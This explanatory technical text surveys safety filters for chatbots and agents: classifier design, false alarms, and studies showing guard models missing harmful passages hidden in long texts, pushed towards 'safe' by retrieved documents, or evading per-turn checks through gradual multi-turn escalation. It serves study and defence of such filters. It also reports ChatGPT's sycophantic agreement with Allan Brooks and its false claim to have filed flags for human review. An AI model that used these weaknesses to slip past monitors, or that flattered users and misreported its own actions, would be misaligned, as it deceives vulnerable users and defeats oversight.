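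Cunningham and colleagues tested an exchange classifier, a filter that reads both the input and the output. People tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and an attack counted as a serious breach if it got detailed answers to more than five. Separate input and output filters allowed 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier allowed 2 in 226,000. The breach rate fell by about half, but the difference could be due to chance. At the separate filters' rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four breaches on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The exchange classifier also cost 50 percent more to run.

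Some harms appear only over a longer stretch of conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a model prompted to detect signs of unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. The model checks each user message and each reply in turn, together with the whole conversation before it. The added context gives the filter more evidence but also more irrelevant text.

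### Checking a reply while it streams

Chatbots usually show a reply as the model writes it. If a filter needs the finished reply, the user has to wait. A filter that checks the text in small batches can stop the reply partway, but by then the user may have read the beginning, so some systems hold back a short stretch of text until the filter has passed it. An action such as a refund has to wait until the check is complete.

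Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe on the average logit of the latest 16 tokens. Suppose harmless tokens score −4 and one odd token scores 8. The average rises only to (15 × −4 + 8) / 16 = −3.25, which is still clearly harmless. If high-scoring tokens keep coming, the average passes zero at the sixth one, so smoothing delays a correct flag by a few words. In live use, the probe instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and takes less memory.

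Training labels cause another difficulty when they cover a whole exchange, because the harmless opening of a harmful reply then also counts as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with the most weight on the tokens with the highest scores, so it can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. Alfano and colleagues instead divided conversations into separate requests, actions and explanations, and labelled each one. If the model refuses a harmful request, their probe's score should fall again so that the refusal can reach the user.

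### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests are among the best-documented in live use. They are based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Language models use these rules to generate training examples for the filters.

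Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers, from January 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that version added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

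The 2026 version sends all traffic through a probe. About 5.5 percent of exchanges look suspicious enough to go to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

In a one-month trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, this system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. Out of 100,000 exchanges, the probe would send about 5,500 for a second look, and about 50 would end in a refusal. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flag leads to a second look, not a refusal. The combination also works well because the mistakes of the probe and the text classifier are less correlated than those of two text classifiers.

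The table shows how the design developed:

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

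Overhead fell sharply, to about 1 percent in the final system by Anthropic's figures. The improvement in protection is less certain, because the result in the last row is based on a single serious breach in 198,000 attempts. The three later systems together had 8 breaches in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs protect better than the first, but not that the last is the best of the three. No participant in the final test found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most of the target questions. Experts outside the test programme did find some against the system in the third row, with considerable effort.

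The size of the drop in wrongful refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic claims an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent. Measured from the 0.073 percent in the table, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. These rates also apply only to a narrow and rare subject. A filter for harassment or bad medical advice would have to judge many more borderline messages.

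### Rare harms and false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless, even if it classifies nearly all requests correctly. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. It flags 90 of the harmful requests and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of the 1,089 flagged requests, or 8.3 percent, are harmful.

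With b for the share of requests that are harmful, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is

share of flags that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Real harms can be even rarer. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes an OpenAI estimate that 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the same filter would catch 9 of the 10 such messages in every 100,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show such signs. With 800 million users, that is 560,000 people a week, which is too many to ignore even though most flags would be wrong.

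The filter in the first example is still useful. A flagged request is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and a reviewer looking for harm has to read 1,089 requests instead of 100,000. A second check can greatly reduce that number. If it catches 95 percent of the remaining harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, it leaves about 86 harmful requests and 20 false alarms, so four flags in five are correct. In practice the second check will probably do worse, because harmless requests that one filter wrongly flags tend to be hard for other filters to classify too.

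### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also loses some of the catches. To see how quickly, assume that the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the filter again has 90 percent recall at a 1 percent false positive rate. For the same 100,000 requests, four thresholds would give these results:

| False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
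|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 46 | 54 | 10 | 82% |

The best row depends on the filter's purpose. The first suits a low-compute filter that only selects what a second filter checks. The last suits a filter that blocks people automatically, though it misses more than half of the harmful content. Only a filter that moves the two curves further apart can reduce both errors at once.

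The right threshold also depends on the traffic. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set it using a labelled sample of their own conversations, since the false positive rate on a benchmark may not hold elsewhere.

### After a flag

The software can block a flagged message, change it, send it to a stricter model or refer it to a person. Blocking makes sense when the harm is severe and most flags are right. Changing the message works when the problem is in one part of it, such as a card number. The main model can also rewrite the reply, but the new version needs checking too. The stricter model might be a slower guard model, or an assistant that may answer only from approved text.

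People can judge cases that models can't, but reviewing flags quickly uses up their time. At two minutes per flag, 1,089 flags take about 36 hours to review.

One filter can lead to several of these actions. As Pham and colleagues describe, a system can block messages with high scores, pass those with low scores and refer the rest to a person. This works only if the scores match real frequencies, so that about nine in ten messages with a score of 0.9 are harmful. Every public guard model the researchers tested gave scores that were off by more than 30 points on average for at least one unfamiliar type of input. Harmful messages with wrongly low scores pass automatically, and correct verdicts with scores too close to the middle fill the review queue with messages the filter could have handled alone.

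Companies can measure how often a filter would block legitimate messages before they let it block anything. Airbnb ran its filters on real traffic without letting them act, and found that one configuration would have blocked too many. Its software also deletes blocked messages from the conversation history so they can't influence later replies.

### Flags on a million-word conversation

A flag also has to reach somebody who can act on it. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had made a mathematical discovery on which the fate of the world depended. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange lasted 300 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later obtained the transcript from Brooks. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), published that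 October, reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

Adler ran those tools himself after the conversation was over. They were open-source classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presented the joint research in March, about two months before Brooks's conversation. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that the classifiers detected "unwavering agreement" in more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and affirmation of his uniqueness in more than 90 percent, and that OpenAI has not said whether it uses them on live conversations. Adler's analysis shows only that the classifiers could have flagged the conversation as it happened, although he told Nolan that the signal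 was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which could suggest that OpenAI had live flags and ignored them.

The percentages also come from a single conversation, chosen because it went badly, so they don't give a false positive rate. If the same classifiers find unwavering agreement in half of all ordinary chats, a live filter built on them would have raised too many false alarms for Brooks's case to stand out.

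When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it falsely told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that people at OpenAI would review them. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or find out whether an automatic flag exists. A spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version and that the company had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team several times, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

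## How context weakens the filters themselves

A guard model generates its verdict the way any language model generates its next token, so unrelated text in its input can change whether a message passes. An error rate measured on short, isolated messages may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same filter errs in a RAG system or a long chat.

### Flips caused by retrieved documents

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets. Each guard judged every request twice, once alone and once with five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. The guards were three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, all at temperature zero. The paper also tested the guards on outputs. Eight language models answered the requests with the paragraphs in their prompts, and the guards judged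 the 54,179 replies with and without the paragraphs.

The main measure was the flip rate:

flip rate = items whose verdict changes when the documents are added / all items

On average, input verdicts flipped in 10.9 percent of cases (3 to 24 percent, depending on the guard) and output verdicts in 8.4 percent (5 to 15 percent).

A flip rate can be computed without labels, but it also counts flips that correct a mistake. Every request was harmful, so the researchers could check the input flips directly. On average, 72 percent of them went from right to wrong, and the share of harmful requests that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. The replies had no labels, so the team judged 150 of the output flips by hand, and 64 percent went from right to wrong. In a larger hand-labelled set of 200, nearly half the flips went from safe to unsafe, so some of the new errors were false alarms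 rather than missed harm.

The flip rate also has no correction for chance. The gpt-oss guards write reasoning before their verdict, and such text can vary between runs even at temperature zero. A repeat run without documents would show how many of their flips the documents caused.

One paragraph was enough to cause most of the flips. For gpt-oss-20b as an output filter, the flip rate was 12.4 percent with one paragraph and 15.5 percent with eight. But adding paragraphs continued to change the direction of the flips. Errors made up 55 percent of Llama Guard 4's input flips with one paragraph and 95 percent with ten. The first paragraph mostly made the guard's verdicts less stable, and the later ones pushed them towards "safe".

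The paragraphs also pushed verdicts towards "safe" on 1,569 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. About 14 percent of those verdicts flipped, but only a third of the flips were errors, because a guard that leans towards "safe" raises fewer false alarms. She and colleagues call this lean a benign-context bias. The paragraphs acted partly like a higher threshold, so an operator could offset that part of the effect by lowering the threshold, but flips towards "unsafe" would remain.

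Other changes to the set-up made less difference. Random paragraphs caused fewer flips than relevant ones in most output filters, but more in two of the five input filters. A different search method lowered flip rates but did not eliminate flips. More reasoning reduced gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about a fifth of cases. A prompt telling the guards to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips in all five output filters and three of the five input filters, but in four of the input filters a larger share of the remaining flips were errors.

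### Hiding the documents from the filter

The obvious remedy is to withhold the documents from the filter. This usually makes sense for an input filter, because the customer didn't write the documents and they are rarely relevant to what the customer wants.

It works less well for an output filter. Suppose the shop's assistant replies, "It went to 14 Mill Lane." The reply breaks the privacy rule if the address isn't the customer's own, and a filter can't tell whether it is without the order record. This may explain why about a third of the hand-labelled output flips were corrections, since the replies were written with the paragraphs in context and some would have been hard to judge without them.

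A filter that doesn't check the documents also can't detect a harmful one. Such documents were rare in the earlier experiment by An and colleagues, but they made unsafe replies much more likely. The software could check each document separately, but if each check had a 1 percent false positive rate, about 5 percent of harmless sets of five documents would be wrongly flagged. Separate checks would also miss a reply that is harmful only when combined with its source.

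### A harmful passage in a long text

She and colleagues added a few paragraphs. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, went much further, placing a short test item inside up to 32,768 words of Wikipedia. They first removed every stretch of Wikipedia that any of several guard models marked as unsafe. The test covered 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 rows of results. Across these rows, recall on unsafe items fell by 50 points on average between 256 and 32,768 words. The table gives recall for six of them, in percent:

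| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 32.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

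WildGuard and PolyGuard scored similarly on short texts but were 73 points apart at 4,096 words, so a benchmark of short texts is a poor way to choose a filter for long ones. Some of WildGuard's drop came from formatting failures. At the longest setting, about 40 percent of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and the researchers counted those as wrong.

The guards' performance on harmless items hardly changed, falling by 1.3 points on average, so an operator who watches only for false alarms would not notice the drop in recall. Recall fell somewhat less, by 33 to 41 points, when the filler was real chats, program code or Chinese text. Guards generally caught the harmful passage more often at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle.

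A longer text gives a filter more to process and makes the harmful part a smaller share of the whole. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts in which the unsafe item repeats until it fills the whole text. With the stricter setting for each model, average recall fell from 85.4 to 67.5 percent in the repeated texts and from 76.0 to 25.1 percent in the padded ones. Dilution therefore accounts for most of the loss, but the 18-point drop without it is still large. The researchers attribute that drop to length-related causes such as the limits of a model's context window.

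### From attention to the verdict

In six of the guards, the researchers measured how much attention the position that produces the verdict paid to the unsafe passage. This attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest padded texts. The longest texts were 128 times the length of the shortest, so the guards still focused on the passage far more than they would have if they had spread their attention evenly. The logit gap between "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank, and in several guards it fell below zero for many of the texts, which makes the verdict "safe". In the repeated texts, however, attention to the unsafe content rose with length, and the gap showed no general decline.

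These measurements are correlated even after controlling for length, but correlation doesn't prove that one causes the next, so Chen and colleagues ran two interventions. When they hid everything but the unsafe passage and the guard's instructions, recall on long texts rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. When they instead strengthened attention to the passage eightfold in the 5 percent of heads that best singled it out, recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had no effect. The selected heads do contribute, but strengthening them produces only part of the gain that comes from hiding the padding.

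In a control test that hid the unsafe passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guards still labeled the text "unsafe" in 24.0 percent of cases. The recall figures may therefore include some long texts that the guards flagged for reasons largely unrelated to the harmful passage.

### Checking in chunks

If dilution is the main problem, the software can split the text into chunks, have the guard check each one separately, and flag the whole text if any chunk is unsafe. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3 percent of a 32,768-word text but can fill most of a 128-word chunk. Using 128-word chunks raised the six guards' average F1 on the longest texts from 40.2 to 77.4 percent. On 256-word texts, splitting lowered the average slightly.

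Chen and colleagues then chose the chunk size based on the text's length and whether it was a request or a reply. Across five test sets, including two of long attack prompts, the main score rose by 22 points on average. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were already fairly steady, gained almost nothing. The guard had to process 1.4 times as many tokens for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest.

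Every chunk is also another chance for a false alarm. If each of N chunks has a false positive rate f and the errors are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f at 1 percent and 64 chunks, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47 percent. To keep that chance at 1 percent, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.016 percent per chunk. With the bell curves assumed in the previous section, a threshold that strict would catch only about half of the harmful chunks.

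The measured false alarm rates were close to this worked example, though for a more complicated reason. The six guards wrongly flagged 14.2 percent of harmless texts that fitted into a single chunk, and 34.9 to 44.3 percent of those with 64 chunks, depending on the chunk size. A false alarm would have been almost certain with 64 chunks if each had carried an independent 14.2 percent risk. The added chunks carried less risk because most were plain Wikipedia text, whereas the 14.2 percent comes largely from the harmless test items, some of which were written to look dangerous. The totals are what we would expect if each added chunk had a false positive rate of only 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

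That low rate applies to text from which the researchers had already removed anything their screening guards flagged. Unscreened documents and customer chats would probably produce more false alarms. Even in this test, choosing the chunk size by length raised the overall false positive rate from 16.9 to 29.4 percent. Because harmful texts are rare, a filter with that rate is better suited to selecting texts for a second check than to blocking them.

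Filters that read a model's hidden states can weaken with length, just as text-based guards do. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a filter that needs no training and compares a model's hidden states for a new text with those for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples. The filter's AUROC, here the chance that a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one, fell from 0.742 on short inputs to 0.554 on inputs above 1,000 tokens (0.5 is guessing). Adding longer examples for comparison brought it back to 0.722. Scoring each text by the average of its two most suspicious 256-token windows, which can limit the damage from one odd window, brought it to 0.828.

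kNNGuard has a second part, which reads only the first 256 tokens. On long harmful prompts this part did better than the one that read everything, because the harmful topic ran through the whole text and the beginning was a fair sample. It was no use for checking an answer against a retrieved passage, where it did little better than guessing even on short inputs and when Ronchetti removed the 256-token limit. He concludes that its comparison of whole texts is too coarse to show whether a passage supports an answer.

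### Harm spread over several turns

Checking each turn of a conversation separately keeps the surrounding text from diluting a message, but a filter can then miss risks that appear only when messages are read together. For example, a remark about a sleepless month and a later question about how many tablets are in a packet are each ordinary, but together they might call for a different reply. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in conversations with images, describes a related problem in assistants. A model can refuse correctly at one turn and then treat an ambiguous follow-up as a new, harmless question if it doesn't take the earlier turns into account.

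*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the failure by three conditions: the session as a whole violates the policy, every turn scores below the filter's threshold when judged alone, and a score that accounts for the history would cross its own threshold at some turn.

A filter that assesses each message separately can miss evidence that builds up over a conversation. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and a certain kind of message is three times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. One such message raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to about 0.3 percent, which is too low for any reasonable filter to act on. If six appear and each is independent evidence, the odds are multiplied by 3⁶ = 729 and the probability rises to 42 percent, but a filter that starts afresh at each turn still estimates about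 0.3 percent every time.

Testing whether filters catch gradual escalation is harder than it looks. In CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations, all 750 examples of gradual escalation have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison examples have one, so a program that only counts messages can separate them perfectly. The simplest scoring method of Mishra and colleagues, a weighted sum of three warning signs, had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.9999 on this collection. When they compared the same escalating conversations with ordinary three-turn chats, it fell to 0.083, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. One of the warning signs was a change of topic, which is also common in ordinary chats.

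The researchers therefore built a test set in which every session has eight user turns and each harmful session has a harmless twin on the same topic. They also assembled a set of 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, all three turns long. The table gives the AUROC of two small guard models that read the full transcript, and of CRA-Net, a compact network that the researchers trained on their own artificial sessions to update its score at each turn:

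| Filter | Artificial sessions | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.829 | 0.919 |

The two guard models performed indistinguishably on the artificial sessions. In the human-written set, the attacks and the ordinary chats come from different sources, so a filter might partly be recognising the source rather than the attack. The study also reports a 100 percent false positive rate for Qwen3Guard at a setting that catches 90 percent of the attacks. This is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.997, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

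CRA-Net ranks sessions well, but with its threshold set on artificial sessions, it caught only 20.7 percent of the human-written attacks, at a false positive rate of 1.8 percent. The network takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but computing its inputs takes 73 milliseconds per turn, nearly as long as the 84 milliseconds Llama Guard needs for the whole transcript. By 128 turns, computing the inputs takes 1.7 seconds per turn.

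### Enough history, but not too much

These sessions had three or eight turns, so Qwen3Guard's good score doesn't show that it can follow a conversation that lasts for weeks. A larger version of Qwen3Guard lost more than half its recall on the longest LongGuard texts. A filter needs the history to understand a message such as "and the other one?", but as the history grows, the important part becomes a smaller share of what the filter reads. Splitting the text into chunks makes that share larger but again leaves the filter without the history it needs.

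One compromise is to process the turns separately and then combine the results. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that turns each message into a compact representation, compares the representations across the conversation, and goes back to the details of a message where needed. On 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 of 0.94, which was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative tested, and it had half of Opus's false positive rate. OpenAI's safety summaries, described earlier, have a similar purpose, but a summary helps only if whatever wrote it recognised the warning signs.

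For very long conversations, the share of flagged chunks can be more useful than whether any chunk was flagged. The million words between Allan Brooks and ChatGPT would make about 2,000 chunks of 512 words. At a false positive rate of 0.5 percent per chunk, a harmless conversation of that length would get about ten false flags, so a single flag would be no reason to flag the whole conversation, but hundreds would stand out. Counting flags suits harm that runs through a whole conversation, as it did in Brooks's case, but would probably miss a single dangerous exchange among the ten false flags.

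### Judges that don't update

A filter can also make the opposite mistake of giving the same verdict when the context should change it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as safety judges, including three built for the purpose. They first gave the judges facts that the models might lack. On 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events after July 2024, a short explanation raised the average F1 by 0.06. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew the local terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often when the prompt contained rare words.

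Next the researchers changed the policy. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information on a sensitive topic as unsafe. More than 15 percent of the verdicts on the multilingual prompts should have changed, but only about 5 percent did. Measured against the ordinary policy, the judges were about as accurate when the prompt left it out. They seem to have applied the idea of safety they learned in training, which happened to agree with the ordinary policy.

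This matters for the run-time policies described in the previous section, because a company can edit one and see no error even though the guard behaves much as before. The effect was weaker when the rule had nothing to do with safety. Most judges correctly applied an absurd policy that banned only ball sports, though some still flagged dangerous requests that this policy allowed. The shop's rule about refund promises is closer to the ball-sports rule than to a new definition of self-harm, so a guard model would probably follow it. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", and removing all mention of safety, more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the policy.

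Developers may make a guard rigid on purpose, because one that accepts any new definition of harm will also accept a bad one. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are more vulnerable to false or irrelevant information.

They also report that irrelevant context caused no notable drop in performance, which seems to contradict She and colleagues. But this study added much less text, only an explanation meant for a different prompt, while She and colleagues added several paragraphs. It also measured performance by F1, which can stay level while individual verdicts flip in both directions, as average accuracy did in the experiments with nonsense text.

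### Filters that fail together

Companies often put several filters in a row, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10 percent of harmful messages and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. With a correlation ρ between their misses, the figure is

chance that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

At a correlation of 0.5 it is 5.5 percent, and at 1 the second filter adds nothing.

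This can happen even if the filters don't influence each other. Suppose a fifth of harmful messages come in long conversations, where each filter misses 42 percent, and the rest come in short ones, where each misses 2 percent. Each filter still misses 10 percent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both filters miss the same message in 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02², or 3.6 percent, of cases, because the long context makes the same messages hard for both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which compares rule-based and language-model checks on the actions of AI agents, cites an older proof by Eckhardt and Lee that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make separately developed programs fail together.

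The LongGuard results suggest how large the effect could be. On 256-word texts, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 16.3 percent of unsafe items and PolyGuard missed 8.1 percent. If their errors were independent, both guards would miss 1.3 percent of unsafe items at that length and 15.4 percent on 32,768-word texts. These were the two steadiest guards in the study, and the 15.4 percent figure assumes that they share no weakness apart from length.

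They probably do share others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of twelve models in which a majority vote among five programs, each written by a different model, improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. It also cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Buying the second filter from another company may therefore help less than choosing one that works differently, such as the probe that Anthropic combined with a text classifier.

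The overlap is hard to measure for the filters that matter most. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences against jailbreaks, including a guard model that blocked 96 percent of the attacked prompts. With so few failures to compare, every correlation involving that guard was close to zero. A company could easily mistake this for evidence that its filters fail independently. It would learn more by inserting harmful passages into long conversations, running all its filters on the same conversations, and counting how many passages get past every filter.

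## Output validators and retries

Filters look for harmful messages, but a refund decision can be harmless and still be wrong. Output validators look for such mistakes, usually in a loop:

1. Parse the output, which means turning the model's text into a record that a program can read.
2. Test the record.
3. If it passes, accept it and carry out any action.
4. If it fails in a way that code can fix, repair it and test it again.
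5. Otherwise, send the model the error message and ask for a new output.
6. After a set number of attempts, send a fixed reply or pass the case to a person.

*ABDA-NL* (2026), a program for exploring the arguments in a scenario, uses a short version of this loop. Its server checks every citation and quotation in a draft answer against the source documents. If the draft fails, the server returns it to the model once, with a description of the problem. If the new draft fails too, the user sees only a short notice.

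### One refund, three tests

Suppose the assistant answers the question about the $80 kettle with a record of four fields:

- decision: approve
- order: 1042
- amount: 80
- message: "We'll refund your $80. Your kettle came 24 days ago, and you have 60 days to ask."

The schema check covers only the record's form. The decision has to be "approve", "deny" or "escalate", the amount has to be a positive number, and the message has to stay under 400 characters. This record passes, but it would also pass if the amount were 8,000.

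The business rules use the shop's own data. The program looks up order 1042 and finds that it belongs to the logged-in customer, who received it 24 days ago, paid $80 and has not had a refund. The refund is within the 30-day period and the $100 limit, so it passes.

The last test compares the message with the policy page. The message promises 60 days but the page allows 30, so the output fails even though the decision is right. The software sends the error back, the model corrects the number, and the new record passes all three tests. The software sends the payment only after the record passes, because if it paid before testing, a retry could refund the customer twice.

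Models still often break the required format when only the prompt asks for it. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on a three-step question-answering task, with each step's schema stated in the prompt. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7 percent passed. Some of the others failed only because the model had wrapped the record in formatting marks, which code can strip without calling the model again. Counting those as passes raises the figure to 85.8 percent. Across all attempts, however, stripping the marks fixed only 48 percent of the wrapped outputs, because the rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit.

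Sometimes outputs fail validation because the schema is too strict. One Claude model failed mostly by running slightly over the length limits, and when Verma tested the same outputs against higher limits, all 18 of its length failures disappeared.

### Code, databases and models

The schema check and the business rules are ordinary code, so the rest of the chat can't change their result for a given record. The comparison with the policy page usually needs a language model, because the assistant could word a promise of 60 days in many ways. That model also reads a prompt, so its result can change with the context in that prompt, as a guard model's can.

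Code loses that immunity if it takes its data from the conversation. For example, it might check only that a value the assistant gives to a tool, such as an order number, appears somewhere in the chat. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that 73.2 percent of supported values appeared in the dialogue, but so did 51.1 percent of unsupported ones. Models often build a wrong value from unrelated pieces of the conversation.

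### Permission checks before an action

Some rules are about the conversation itself. An airline may require its agent to offer insurance, or get the customer's explicit consent, before booking a flight. Code that sees only the booking details can't check whether the agent did either.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, estimate that about two thirds of the requirements in an airline customer-service test are procedural in this way. They compared two kinds of permission check, which run just before the agent changes a booking. ToolGuard is code that reads only the details of the proposed change. PolicyGuard is a language model that reads the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation, and tells the agent what is missing. Each agent attempted 50 tasks four times. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded all four times, in percent:

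| Agent | No check | Code (ToolGuard) | Model (PolicyGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

Claude did worse with ToolGuard's code than with no check at all. ToolGuard blocked legitimate changes, and of the 26 tasks that required a change, Claude completed only 5 every time, down from 13. With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused correctly every time on the 24 tasks that required refusal. But each task is worth two percentage points, and the overall gain for some of the agents could be due to chance.

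PolicyGuard's model needed the conversation to judge changes correctly. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a version of PolicyGuard, it allowed no changes in 104 runs that required one. But the conversation can also mislead a checker that needs it. PolicyGuard used the same model as the agent it was checking, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes than models from different developers.

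*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two kinds of check. A model writes code in advance that tests each proposed database change against the policy and the records, and an independent model reviews the agent's work against a checklist of the steps it should have taken. A company can also turn some procedural rules into exact ones. For example, if the customer has to press a button to confirm the refund, the software can record the consent, and code can check for that record.

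### Grounding checks

A grounding check tests whether the sources support an answer. It splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with the sources, and combines the results. The kettle message makes three claims: the refund is $80, the kettle came 24 days ago, and the customer has 60 days to ask. Judged against the order record and the policy page, only the last claim is wrong.

One way to combine the results, which *GSAR* (2026) describes in the evaluation toolkit RAGAS, is to take the fraction of claims that have support:

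score = supported claims / all claims

The kettle message scores 67 percent, the same as a message with a trivial error in one of its three claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a stricter rule that flags the whole response if even one claim is confidently contradicted.

LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for these checkers, contains 29,320 test claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its headline figure is

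balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught)

averaged over eleven datasets. Guessing scores 50 percent. In November 2026 the best systems scored about 79.5 percent. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51 for a product they sell, which combines three models, and 79.45 for the best single model. Their system kept 81.9 percent of the supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of the unsupported ones.

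They describe two kinds of error. Checkers miss a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct summary, such as a wrong quantity or two sides swapped. On summaries of full news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, and one of its component models alone caught 21. Checkers also reject fair paraphrases, or claims with a trivial detail missing from the source. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, all the leading systems score only about 60 percent.

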